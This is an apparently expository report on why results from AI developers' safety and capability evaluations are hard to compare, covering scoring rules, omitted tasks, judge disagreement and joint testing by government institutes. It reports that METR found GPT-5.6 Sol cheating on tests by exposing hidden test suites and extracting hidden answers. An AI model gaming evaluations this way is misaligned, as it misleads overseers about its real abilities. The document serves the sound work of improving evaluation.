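The Future of Life Institute table covers eight developers and their 2025 models. Another Future of Life Institute table, on somewhat older models, records attempts and safeguards. The comparison below combines the two for the four developers that described their tests in most detail:

| Detail | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
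| Biology tasks | Virology, laboratory skills, evading DNA-order screening, computational biology | Virology, laboratory troubleshooting, stages of creating a biological threat | Virology, laboratory skills, weapons-related knowledge | Virology, laboratory protocols, weapons-related knowledge |
| Cyber tasks | Public benchmarks, 23 private challenges, simulated networks | Hacking challenges, 5 longer simulated operations | Three sets of hacking challenges, 8 skill tests | Two public benchmarks |
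| Attempts per hacking challenge | 30 | 12 | Not mentioned | Not listed |
| Cyber tools | Linux system with standard hacking tools | Linux system with tool access | Command line and Python | Agent software built on the UK government's Inspect |
| Version without safeguards | Tested | Tested | Not mentioned | Not listed |
| Human baseline in biology | Yes | Yes | Accounts differ | Not listed |
| Final tests on the released version | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes |

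Anthropic counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, while OpenAI allowed 12, so Anthropic's rule would tend to give a model a higher score on the same challenges. Because the test sets are small, a single task can also change a score substantially. One more success would add 4.3 percentage points on Anthropic's 23 private challenges and 20 on OpenAI's five simulated operations.

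Anthropic and OpenAI both tested "helpful-only" versions of their models. If a developer tests only the released version, a model that can answer the questions but refuses to may score as low as one that can't.

The Future of Life Institute's summary table lists human and expert baselines for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Reed and colleagues found that Google compared the model only with other Gemini models. The two groups may have read different versions of Google's report. Either way, a reader who needs the human baseline can't rely on the table and has to check the report itself.

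Any single comparison can include only a few of the eight developers in the table. Meta gave no methodological details for its biology tests, and the table has no described biology or cyber tests for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The remaining four rarely used the same test in the same form. For example, only Anthropic and xAI list Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, so a comparison of Cybench results would have at most two sources.

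More recent reports have some of the same problems. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview as an example. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and the research centre CETaS published independent evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative kind of disclosure now available. But Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment and relied heavily on internal methods, so outsiders can't reproduce the results behind its safety claims.

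Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers who can't publish sensitive evidence should show it to confidential reviewers. If even that is too risky, they should make a weaker claim rather than assert that a model is below a danger threshold. The proposal covers papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, but developers could apply the same rule to their own reports.

### When a developer leaves out tasks

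SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks. Anthropic ran all 500 from Claude 4 onwards, while OpenAI reported results on only 477 from o3-mini onwards, leaving out 4.6% of the tasks. The benchmark measures capability, not safety, but both companies have also used it to assess whether models could automate AI research. OpenAI has since stopped using it because it concluded that the results were no longer a meaningful measure of coding ability.

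Suppose a model scores *s* on *n* of a benchmark's *N* tasks. At worst it would have failed all the missing tasks, and at best it would have solved them all. Its score on the full set, *F*, therefore lies within these bounds:

(n/N) × s ≤ F ≤ (n/N) × s + (N − n)/N.

If 23 of 500 tasks are missing, a model's possible scores on the full set span 4.6 percentage points (23/500). For example, a model that solves 380 of 477 tasks scores 79.7%, but on all 500 it would have scored between 76.0% and 80.6%. A rival that scored 79% on the full set could therefore have done better or worse than this model, while one that scored 82% would have done better.

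As a quick screen, readers can therefore ignore any gap smaller than 4.6 points. A larger gap can't be due to the missing tasks alone, though it may have other causes. The screen is conservative, since in the example a rival would need to score only 0.9 points higher or 3.7 points lower for the order to be certain. If both developers leave out tasks, the uncertainties add up. Anthropic ran 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so comparing its score with one on OpenAI's 477 tasks involves a combined uncertainty of up to 6.8 points.

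The bounds hold whatever the results on the missing tasks would have been. If OpenAI had dropped 23 tasks at random, a score of 80% on the rest would estimate the full-set score with a standard error of only about 0.4 points. But developers usually have practical reasons for leaving tasks out, and the omitted tasks may be unusually hard or easy.

When a benchmark has few tasks, leaving some out can make a comparison useless. Google ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering, and left out two because of security concerns about internet access. If each task were scored from 0 to 100, the average across all seven could vary by about 29 points depending on the two missing scores.

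The calculation also can't correct for differences in settings. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a planning tool, removed the tool and turned off extended reasoning for Claude 4, then turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6. Nobody can say in advance how many tasks such a change could affect, so the only certain bounds are 0% and 100%.

A change in the number of runs averaged is less serious than it looks. Anthropic averaged its results over 25 runs for Opus 4.6 and over 5 for Opus 4.7. More runs reduce random error but don't change the expected score, so both averages still estimate the same kind of quantity. Giving credit for any success in 25 attempts would measure a different quantity.

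Sometimes an entire result is missing, not just a few tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) compiles seven indicators for ten models from system cards and other public evidence. It marks 13 of the 70 values as estimates, but its separate table of source availability classifies 27 as estimated. Only two models had a publicly reported result for resistance to 100 attack attempts. A missing result on a scale from 0 to 1 could be any value in that range, so an estimate adds an assumption but no new measurement.

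Ulurmak and Kurban warn that putting results on a common scale doesn't make the test methods equivalent, and they don't offer their table as a ranking. A heterogeneity test would be misleading on such data because it would treat the researchers' estimates as independent measurements.

### Three time horizons for one model

A complete set of tasks can still give very different results if evaluators disagree about what counts as success. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

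In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that a task forbids. In some cases Sol submitted code designed to reveal a hidden set of tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

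| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The calculation is similar to the one for bounds on missing tasks. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which three succeed honestly, three fail and four involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Discarding the four attempts gives 50%, but this assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the other six.

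That assumption is doubtful because a model may be more likely to cheat on tasks it can't otherwise solve. Discarding the cheating attempts in METR's test also left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The confidence interval under the standard scoring rule ends at 40 hours, so both other estimates fall outside it. The interval covers chance error under that rule but not uncertainty about which rule to use.

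The scoring rule could also affect rankings. According to Transformer, the standard rule places Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success might put Sol ahead of both, but METR would have to rescore the other models the same way to confirm that. METR adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat, so another evaluator might observe a different rate with the same model.

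When assessing danger, it isn't clear whether cheating should count as success or failure. A model that finds a hidden test suite hasn't shown that it can do the intended work, so counting cheating as success overstates its engineering ability. But it has shown some skill at getting around restrictions, which matters to anyone concerned about cyberattacks or loss of control. Reporting the cheating rate separately lets readers see both.

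METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. By publishing all three values instead of only the standard figure of 11.3 hours, METR let readers see how much the result depended on the scoring rule.

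### Databases that compare reported results

Checking reports by hand is slow, and researchers have begun to build databases that reduce this work. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for results and a public collection covering more than 22,000 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, the settings, the score, and what the score means. It can also include the individual questions and answers. If two sources report different scores for the same model, the database keeps both.

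LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU in one report and 48.8 in another because the evaluation software differed. Batzner and colleagues reran published evaluations of three models on fourteen benchmarks and found less obvious problems. For one benchmark, the original runs and the reruns used different examples despite following the same instructions. For another, the published records of one family of models contained only empty answers, which had scored zero.

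The database lacks details that were never recorded. 98% of its entries omit the service that ran the model or mark it as unknown. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of entries include the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Its website covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Each card shows whether the published settings are enough to repeat a test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result and whether different reports are comparable.

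To judge whether results are comparable, the software first matches different names for the same model and benchmark. It then groups results that use the same metric and flags scores within a group that differ by more than 5%. It also checks separately for differences in settings and organisations, and lists the settings that differ. The matching can introduce errors. For example, the software treats "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as the same model, but "gpt-4-0613" is a dated version and "gpt-4" may refer to a later one.

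The comparability signal shows readers where to look, but it isn't a statistical test. It uses the same threshold for every benchmark and ignores chance error. Suppose the threshold is five percentage points, and two organisations each test the same model on their own random sample of 100 questions. If the model's true score is 80%, their results will differ by more than five points about one time in three. With 10,000 questions each, the signal would not flag a difference of three points, even though that is more than five standard errors.

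A fixed threshold is particularly unsuitable for rare failures. If one organisation reports a harmful-response rate of 1% and another reports 4% for the same model, the second rate is four times as high, but a five-point threshold would miss the difference. Dividing the difference by its standard error and also showing the ratio between the rates would give a better signal.

Despite these weaknesses, the findings help explain why comparisons between developers are difficult. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Both the developer and an outside organisation had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside organisations' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some settings may be missing because the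 databases failed to extract information that developers had published elsewhere.

For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than the threshold in 7.2% of pairs with several reporters, and in 94 of the 181 groups (51.9%) in which several organisations had reported the same metric. The second rate is more useful here because it covers results that are meant to be directly comparable. It may not hold for single-source results, since organisations may be more likely to retest popular or disputed models.

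Only 0.8% of public safety benchmarks had results from developers alone, a smaller share than for other kinds of benchmark. The share for AI agent benchmarks was 15.1%. But many of the dangerous-capability tests in system cards are private, so no outside organisation can add a second result unless the developer shares the test.

### Common settings or each developer's own tools

One response to these problems is to require every developer to use the same tasks, number of attempts and tools. Governments have begun to write guidance on this, but so far it is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft from CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, on how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results.

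An international network of government institutes built on that draft in July. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes scoring a model's answers from generating them. Evaluators comparing models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, but how far they should standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn.

The main argument against testing all models with the same settings is that developers train models to work with particular tools. A model may perform badly in unfamiliar software even though an attacker could easily run it in the software it was trained for. If a test is meant to find the most dangerous thing a model can do, using the same settings may underestimate some models more than others.

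There is some evidence that the choice of tools affects a model's results, but a developer's own tools are not always the best. Batzner and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 on a benchmark of reproducing scientific results, using both Anthropic's Claude Code and CORE-Agent. One model was substantially more accurate with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, while the other was less accurate. Developers therefore need to show by experiment that their preferred tools produce a model's best performance.

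Testing models with common tools shows how they perform under the same conditions, while testing them with the best available tools shows how much each model can do. Evaluators who want to know how much each model can do should put a similar amount of effort into every model. Otherwise, a developer that spends a month improving its own model's tools and an afternoon on a competitor's will mostly measure that difference in effort. NAAIMES recommends documenting each change to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

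An outside evaluator could also test each model with both common tools and its developer's tools, and publish both scores. Suppose model A scores 50% with common tools and 65% with its developer's, while model B scores 55% and 58%. B is better with common tools, but A is more capable at its best, and a regulator concerned about misuse should give more weight to the scores with developers' tools. Testing both ways costs about twice as much, but it measures the effect of the tools.

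## Three government institutes test the same model

When several organisations test the same model, their results differ only because of their methods and chance. With this shared reference model, the earlier equation becomes yᵢ = θ + δᵢ + εᵢ, where θ is the same for every source. Subtracting one source's figure from another's removes θ and leaves the difference in method effects plus chance error. It also removes any method effect that all the sources share, so agreement between them doesn't prove that their figures are right.

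In October and November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had its US, UK and Singapore members test Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used public tests of school mathematics and reading comprehension, and the US institute added a multilingual test. None of these measures safety, and the Network acknowledged that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. The Network wanted to learn how institutes could test together, so the three institutes recorded their settings and met weekly to compare results.

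### The mathematics test before and after debugging

GSM8K contains 1,319 test problems in school arithmetic, each with a single number as its answer. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step before answering. The US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples, but their scores differed by 6.5 percentage points.

| Institute | Accuracy before debugging | Standard error | Accuracy after debugging | Standard error |
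|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 0.83 | 96.2% | 0.53 |
| UK | 94.8% | 0.61 | 94.8% | 0.61 |
| US | 96.4% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.51 |

The Network reports the UK score with ± 0.6 and the US score with ± 0.5 but doesn't define the ±. For 1,319 problems, the formula for the standard error of a proportion gives 0.61 and 0.51, so the ± values are almost certainly standard errors. The Network gives no ± for Singapore's score, so the one in the table is calculated with the same formula.

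The institutes shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to output parsing, which is how the software finds the final number in a written answer, and to limits on answer length. If the software misses the number or cuts the model off too early, a correct solution counts as wrong. Correcting this raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points, or about 83 problems, and lowered the apparent error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%. A developer with a similar fault in its scoring software could report almost three times its model's real failure rate.

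### Calculating Q, I² and τ

Cochran's Q measures how far several results lie from their common mean, relative to their standard errors. Each result gets a weight, so that precise results count for more:

wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

ȳ = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

The weighted mean is 94.68% before debugging and 95.90% after it. The table shows how much each institute adds to Q.

| Institute | Weight before | Distance from mean | Part of Q | Weight after | Distance from mean | Part of Q |
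|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1.45 | −4.78 | 33.2 | 3.56 | +0.30 | 0.3 |
| UK | 2.69 | +0.12 | 0.0 | 2.69 | −1.10 | 3.3 |
| US | 3.84 | +1.72 | 11.4 | 3.84 | +0.50 | 0.9 |
| **Q** | | | **44.6** | | | **4.5** |

If the scores differed only by chance, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom, so it would average 2 and its p-value would be e^(−Q/2). The p-value is about two in ten billion before debugging and 0.10 after, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Q has little power to detect differences with three sources, so the later result is weak evidence that the institutes' methods now agree.

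I² converts Q into the estimated share of the variation that chance doesn't explain:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, or zero if this is negative.

I², the estimated share of variation between the institutes' results that is due to heterogeneity rather than chance, falls from 42.6/44.6 = 95.5% before debugging to 2.5/4.5 = 56% after it. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 90% to 98% before debugging and 0% to 87% after it, so the later results are consistent with either no heterogeneity or a great deal of it.

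I² is also easy to misread as the size of the disagreement. Suppose the institutes had obtained their pre-debugging scores from only 132 problems. Every squared standard error would be ten times as large, so Q would fall to about 4.5 and I² to about 55%. The 6.5-point gap between the highest and lowest scores would then have almost the same I² as the 1.6-point gap that remained on the full test after debugging.

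The between-source standard deviation, τ, expresses the disagreement in percentage points. A common estimate, the DerSimonian–Laird formula, is

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ), or zero if this is negative.

After debugging, this gives 2.53/6.66 = 0.38, so τ is about 0.6 points, down from about 2.9 before debugging. τ is more useful than I² for judging whether method effects could explain a gap between two published scores, because it is in the same units as the gap.

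### What a fourth institute might find

A prediction interval estimates the range in which a new institute's result would fall, apart from its own chance error. It combines the spread between sources with the uncertainty in their mean:

ȳ* ± t × √(τ² + SE(ȳ*)²)

Here ȳ* is a new weighted mean, with weights 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²). For the debugged scores it is 95.85%, with a standard error of 0.48. The square root is therefore √(0.38 + 0.23) = 0.78 points. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, and statisticians disagree about whether to use k − 2 or k − 1 degrees of freedom. With many sources the choice hardly matters, but with three it does:

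| Degrees of freedom | t | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| k − 2 = 1 | 12.71 | 85.9% to 105.8% |
| k − 1 = 2 | 4.30 | 92.5% to 99.2% |

The wider interval is about three times as wide as the narrower one and includes impossible scores above 100%. It also includes Singapore's original 89.9%, so that result would not stand out as unusual despite its known software fault. The narrower interval excludes 89.9%, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, because both intervals are calculated as if τ were known far more precisely than three scores allow. Anyone who publishes a prediction interval for so few sources should at least state which rule produced it.

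The debugging also weakens all of these calculations. The institutes looked for faults because their scores disagreed, so they could have missed a fault that lowered all three scores equally. After they corrected a score in light of the others, the three results were no longer fully independent, and Q computed afterwards tends to look better than it would in a fresh comparison. The Network discussed registering test plans in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results, which would reduce this problem.

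### Shared problems and paired comparisons

Q also assumes that the chance errors in the three scores are independent, but they aren't, because the institutes used the same 1,319 problems. A problem that is ambiguous or unusually hard for Llama probably lowered all three scores. Much of the standard error comes from the choice of problems, which affects all three scores alike and cancels out when they are compared.

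The standard error of a difference with correlated errors is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. For the UK and US scores this is 0.80 points if ρ is zero and 0.57 if ρ is 0.5. The gap of 1.6 points is then 2.8 standard errors instead of 2.0. Ignoring the correlation makes Q too small and hides real differences in method.

A paired analysis avoids having to guess ρ. It sets aside the problems on which two institutes agree and counts the rest. If b is the number that only the US scored as correct and c the number that only the UK did, McNemar's test uses

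z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

The published totals are enough to limit the possible answers. If each institute scored one answer per problem, the rounded percentages correspond to about 48 failures for the US and 69 for the UK, so b − c is 21. The value of z depends on how many of these failures the two institutes had in common:

| Problems both scored as failures | b | c | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
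| 0 | 69 | 48 | 1.9 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 39 | 18 | 2.8 | 0.005 |
| 48 | 21 | 0 | 4.6 | below 0.001 |

Even with no failures in common, the result would be on the edge of significance, and two people giving the same model the same problems should see many of the same failures. The UK and US methods therefore probably still differed after debugging, although Q did not detect it. The Network doesn't explain the remaining gap. It mentions a shared set of worked examples only for the US and Singapore, so the UK may have used different ones. (For three or more institutes, the paired test is also called Cochran's Q, which is confusing because it is a different test.)

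If each institute ran the test several times, it could also measure how much the model's answers vary between runs and separate that variation from the effect of its settings. NAAIMES, as the Network now calls itself, notes that answers can vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests.

### Two checks from metrology

Metrology, the science of measurement, has long faced the same problem. Laboratories take turns measuring the same object, such as a reference weight, and compare their results. Two of the field's standard checks are easy to apply to test scores.

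The Birge ratio is

R = √(Q / (k − 1)).

If the stated standard errors explain the scatter, R should be near 1. For GSM8K it was 4.7 before debugging and 1.5 after. With three sources, Q reaches significance at the 5% level when R is about 1.7. R contains no more information than Q, but it suggests a simple correction, multiplying the standard errors by R. The combined GSM8K score would then be 95.9% with a standard error of 0.47 instead of 0.31. This correction assumes that every institute understated its error by the same factor, whereas τ adds the same amount of variation to each result.

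The normalised error, Eₙ, compares two results:

Eₙ = |y₁ − y₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

U is the expanded uncertainty, usually two standard errors. By convention, laboratories treat values above 1 as a sign that something needs investigation. Before debugging, Eₙ was 3.3 for Singapore and the US and 2.4 for Singapore and the UK. After debugging it was 0.14 and 0.87. For the UK and the US, with the standard errors as published, it is

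1.6 / √(1.2² + 1.0²) = 1.02.

Eₙ therefore narrowly flags this pair, while Q does not reject agreement among all three. Eₙ compares only the two most distant results and leaves out Singapore's, which is close to the US score. A reader who checks all three pairs is also more likely to get a false alarm. If the methods agreed perfectly and the errors were independent, at least one pair would exceed 1 about 11% of the time, which is close to the p-value from Q.

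The flag may also depend on rounding. Rounding to one decimal place means the actual gap between the UK and the US could have been anywhere from 20 to 22 problems, which would put Eₙ between about 0.95 and 1.07. An institute could reasonably use a value near 1 as a reason to look at the logs, but not to decide whether either score is right. For the UK and US, the paired comparison is much better evidence.

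### Different prompts on purpose

The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for the reading test, SQuAD2.0. The test consists of questions about short passages, including some questions that the passages don't answer, to check whether the model invents a reply. Its F1 score combines precision, which falls when an answer contains wrong material, with recall, which falls when an answer leaves something out.

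| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The US score is 9.4 points above the UK's, or about 19 standard errors. If Singapore's missing standard error was about 0.4, Q is roughly 370, I² is over 99% and τ is about 5 points. The spread here is much larger than for the uncorrected GSM8K scores, but I² is only slightly higher because it was already 95.5% for those scores and can't exceed 100%.

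The US institute spent extra time improving its prompt, so its score is closer to what the model can do with help, while the UK institute's score shows how the model does with simple instructions. The two scores estimate different quantities, so their average would describe neither. No institute made an error that would explain these results, but Q can't distinguish this case from a software fault, because both appear as variation beyond chance. The institutes could tell the two apart only because they had recorded what they did.

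Even these records don't show which choice mattered most. The US differed from the UK in both the reasoning and the instructions, so its 9.4-point lead could come from either or both. Singapore's 4.2-point lead over the UK is easier to interpret because the table lists only one difference, but other details of the prompts may also have differed. To separate the effects, one institute would have to change one choice at a time. The Network suggests reporting the distribution of scores across several prompting strategies.

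Prompt tuning can also inflate a score if evaluators tune the prompt on the same questions they use for the reported result. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in eliciting a model's abilities. It suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the reported result. Scoring fewer questions makes the result less precise. If an institute kept a quarter of GSM8K, about 330 problems, a score of 96% would have a standard error of 1.1 points, twice as large as on the full test.

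### Judges and settings in tests of AI agents

In its next exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tried to remove such differences in advance. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes tests of two open models in ten languages. For the cybersecurity part, members agreed on prompts and software before they began, which made the results quicker to review. Australia and Japan also reran some of the language tests on their own systems to measure the effect of the computing environment, but the paper gives no figures for the reruns.

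The third exercise moved from question-and-answer tests to tests of agents, which use tools and take many steps. The Network released results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), and the full account followed in January 2026. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on hacking.

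In the tests for fraud and leaks, Singapore ran two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two AI judges and human annotators decided whether each agent had behaved safely. The humans judged that the larger agent behaved safely on 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 14% to 35%. With 156 tasks, a safety rate near 46% has a standard error of about 4 points, so many of the smaller gaps between languages could be due to chance.

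The judges often disagreed with the humans. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives average disagreement rates of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. In one task, an agent had to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the judges treated the request as harmless. In other tasks, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Humans counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed it.

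A judge's errors cancel out in the pass rate if it wrongly passes as many tasks as it wrongly fails, but often the errors were not balanced. The judges were more lenient than humans in most languages, though both were stricter in Mandarin. On Farsi tasks about sensitive information, the Canadian institute found that one judge was too lenient in 68% of its disagreements with humans, and the other in 43%. The judges and humans disagreed on about 32% of these tasks. If that rate applied to each judge, the first would overstate the pass rate by about 11 points and the second would understate it by about 4. Changing judges could therefore shift the result by 15 points, more than the uncorrected fault in the GSM8K scores.

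Human annotators also disagreed about whether sending a patient's data to a doctor is safe if the agent hasn't removed the patient's name, and some were quicker than others to mark a case as impossible to classify. Two of the institutes' appendices give different English pass rates for the larger agent, 57.1% and about 60%. Seah and colleagues don't explain the difference, but leaving unclassifiable cases out of the total would produce a difference of this kind.

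The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests, using two open models, labelled E and F, on two public sets of challenges. They began with the same settings and then varied them one at a time. This answers the question that the SQuAD2.0 test left open, at least for these models and tasks:

| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | No significant effect in the overall statistical model |
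| One of the agent's tools removed | No significant effect in the same model; agents usually found another way |
| Limit on text raised from 2.5 to 5 million tokens | Almost no extra tasks solved |
| More than five attempts per task | Little further gain in precision |
| Higher temperature | Lower success for one model, little effect on the other |

Testing two models at the same temperature may not put them under the same conditions. In Seah and colleagues' detailed results, Model E's average score on one set of challenges fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed. (Their list of key findings and UK AISI's summary swap the two models.) Model F's other settings restricted it to the most likely words, which may be why the higher temperature had so little effect. A developer that reports only "temperature 1.0" has therefore not fully described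 its method.

Faults in the test environment also affected the two models differently. In one task, the instructions named the wrong file, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Some of these tasks could still be solved another way, but the shared environment may have lowered one model's score more than the other's, and subtracting one score from the other would not remove that effect.

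### Two institutes, three models

A later exercise comes closest to the situation of developers who build their own tests. Korea and Singapore wrote a common set of realistic office and customer-service tasks, then tested the same three agents with separately built software. The institutes deliberately kept their technical differences to see whether these would change the findings (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). For example, both used another AI model to play the user, but in Korea's set-up the agent had to call this simulated user as a tool, while Singapore's software passed the conversation back and forth automatically.

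Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives the early results. Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times per model and counted a run as fully safe if the agent met every safety condition that applied. Some of the printed counts don't match the percentages, so the table uses the percentages.

| Model | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea | Difference (points) |
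|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56.9% | 34.5% | 22.4 |
| B | 35.5% | 13.5% | 22.0 |
| C | 14.4% | 2.9% | 11.5 |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but Singapore's rates were much higher. If Korea had developed Model A and Singapore had developed Model B, and each had tested only its own model, they would have published rates of 34.5% and 35.5%. Readers would have concluded that the models were about equally safe, although each institute found A more than 20 points safer than B. The difference in test methods would have hidden the difference between the models. The same would happen with Model B in Korea (13.5%) and Model C in Singapore (14.4%).

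Another measure from the same runs makes the institutes' results look more consistent than they were. For Model C, Singapore found that the agent met 63.5% of safety conditions, and Korea found 59.6%. But the institutes left out conditions that never applied, such as a rule about the content of an email the agent failed to send. This removed 26% of the conditions in Singapore and 82% in Korea, so Korea's 59.6% covers only 47 of roughly 260 conditions. If the rest had applied, Korea's figure could have been anywhere from 11%, if the agent met none of them, to 93%, if it met them all. The institutes also excluded runs that exceeded their step limits, which removed 13 of Model C's 110 runs in Singapore and 41 in Korea.

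The AI judges seem less likely to explain the gap between the institutes. When people checked 10% of the runs, they disagreed with the AI judge on 18% of safety decisions in both countries, although the errors could still be in opposite directions. Singapore AISI attributes the gap to differences in set-up and agent software. Safety and correctness results also need separate reporting. In one of Singapore's scenarios, according to *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, two models completed the task correctly in every run but never with full safety.

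### Using a reference model to compare developers

The Korean and Singaporean results also offer a way to test how well a reference model corrects for method effects. Suppose developer 1 reports its own model a and a reference model r, and developer 2 reports its own model b and the same r. The adjusted difference is

(y₁ₐ − y₁ᵣ) − (y₂ᵦ − y₂ᵣ),

where the number identifies the developer and the letter the model. Each developer's method effect cancels out as long as it is the same for both models that the developer tests.

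Suppose Singapore had tested only Models A and B, and Korea only B and C. Comparing A's result in Singapore directly with C's in Korea gives a gap of 54.0 points. The adjusted gap, which uses B as the reference model, adds A's 21.4-point lead over B in Singapore to B's 10.6-point lead over C in Korea, giving 32.0 points. If Korea had tested A and B, and Singapore B and C, the direct gap would be 20.1 points and the adjusted gap 42.1. In the actual tests, A led C by 42.5 points in Singapore and 31.6 in Korea. Both adjusted gaps fall within that range, while both direct gaps fall well outside it.

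The correction is useful but imprecise. It combines four results instead of two, which raises the standard error from about 5 points to 8 in the first example, and further if repeated runs of the same scenario give similar results. The correction also depends on whether the method effect is measured in points or in odds. The institutes differed by 22 points on Models A and B but by 11.5 on C. The effect may be closer to constant in odds, but three models aren't enough to establish this. Reporting results for two or three reference models with low, middling and high scores would show developers whether the correction changes with the score.

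An important advantage of Llama-3.1 405B as a reference model was that people can download it and keep an unchanged copy. A company can update or withdraw a model that customers reach only through its servers. Even with an open model, institutes need to agree on the exact files and software, because a compressed version or a badly configured server can lower performance. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This is a good way to find faults, but an evaluator that keeps adjusting its set-up until the scores match is no longer checking the developer's result independently.

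Llama solved about 96% of the problems in the mathematics test, which left little room for one method to score higher than another. Developers would learn more from a reference model that fails often enough for differences in method to show. They would also need a safety test to run it on, but NAAIMES's current guidance does not cover tests of safeguards, agents or a model's tendency to misbehave. Its members intend to write guidance on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

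## Small panels and low statistical power

When a comparison covers only a few sources or models, one unusual result can decide the outcome. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an example. Among the first seven models tested, those that did well on one agent-safety benchmark tended to do badly on another, with a rank correlation of −0.64 (−1 means opposite orders and +1 means identical ones). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

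### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

A company that builds an AI agent may choose between models based on a single safety score. Wang and colleagues tested whether one benchmark could replace another for this purpose. They ran four benchmarks, using each benchmark's official code, on up to 22 models released by nine companies in 2024 and 2025.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Items | Models with usable results |
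|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe | 571 | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Resist hidden instructions in the results of its tools | 300 | 22 |
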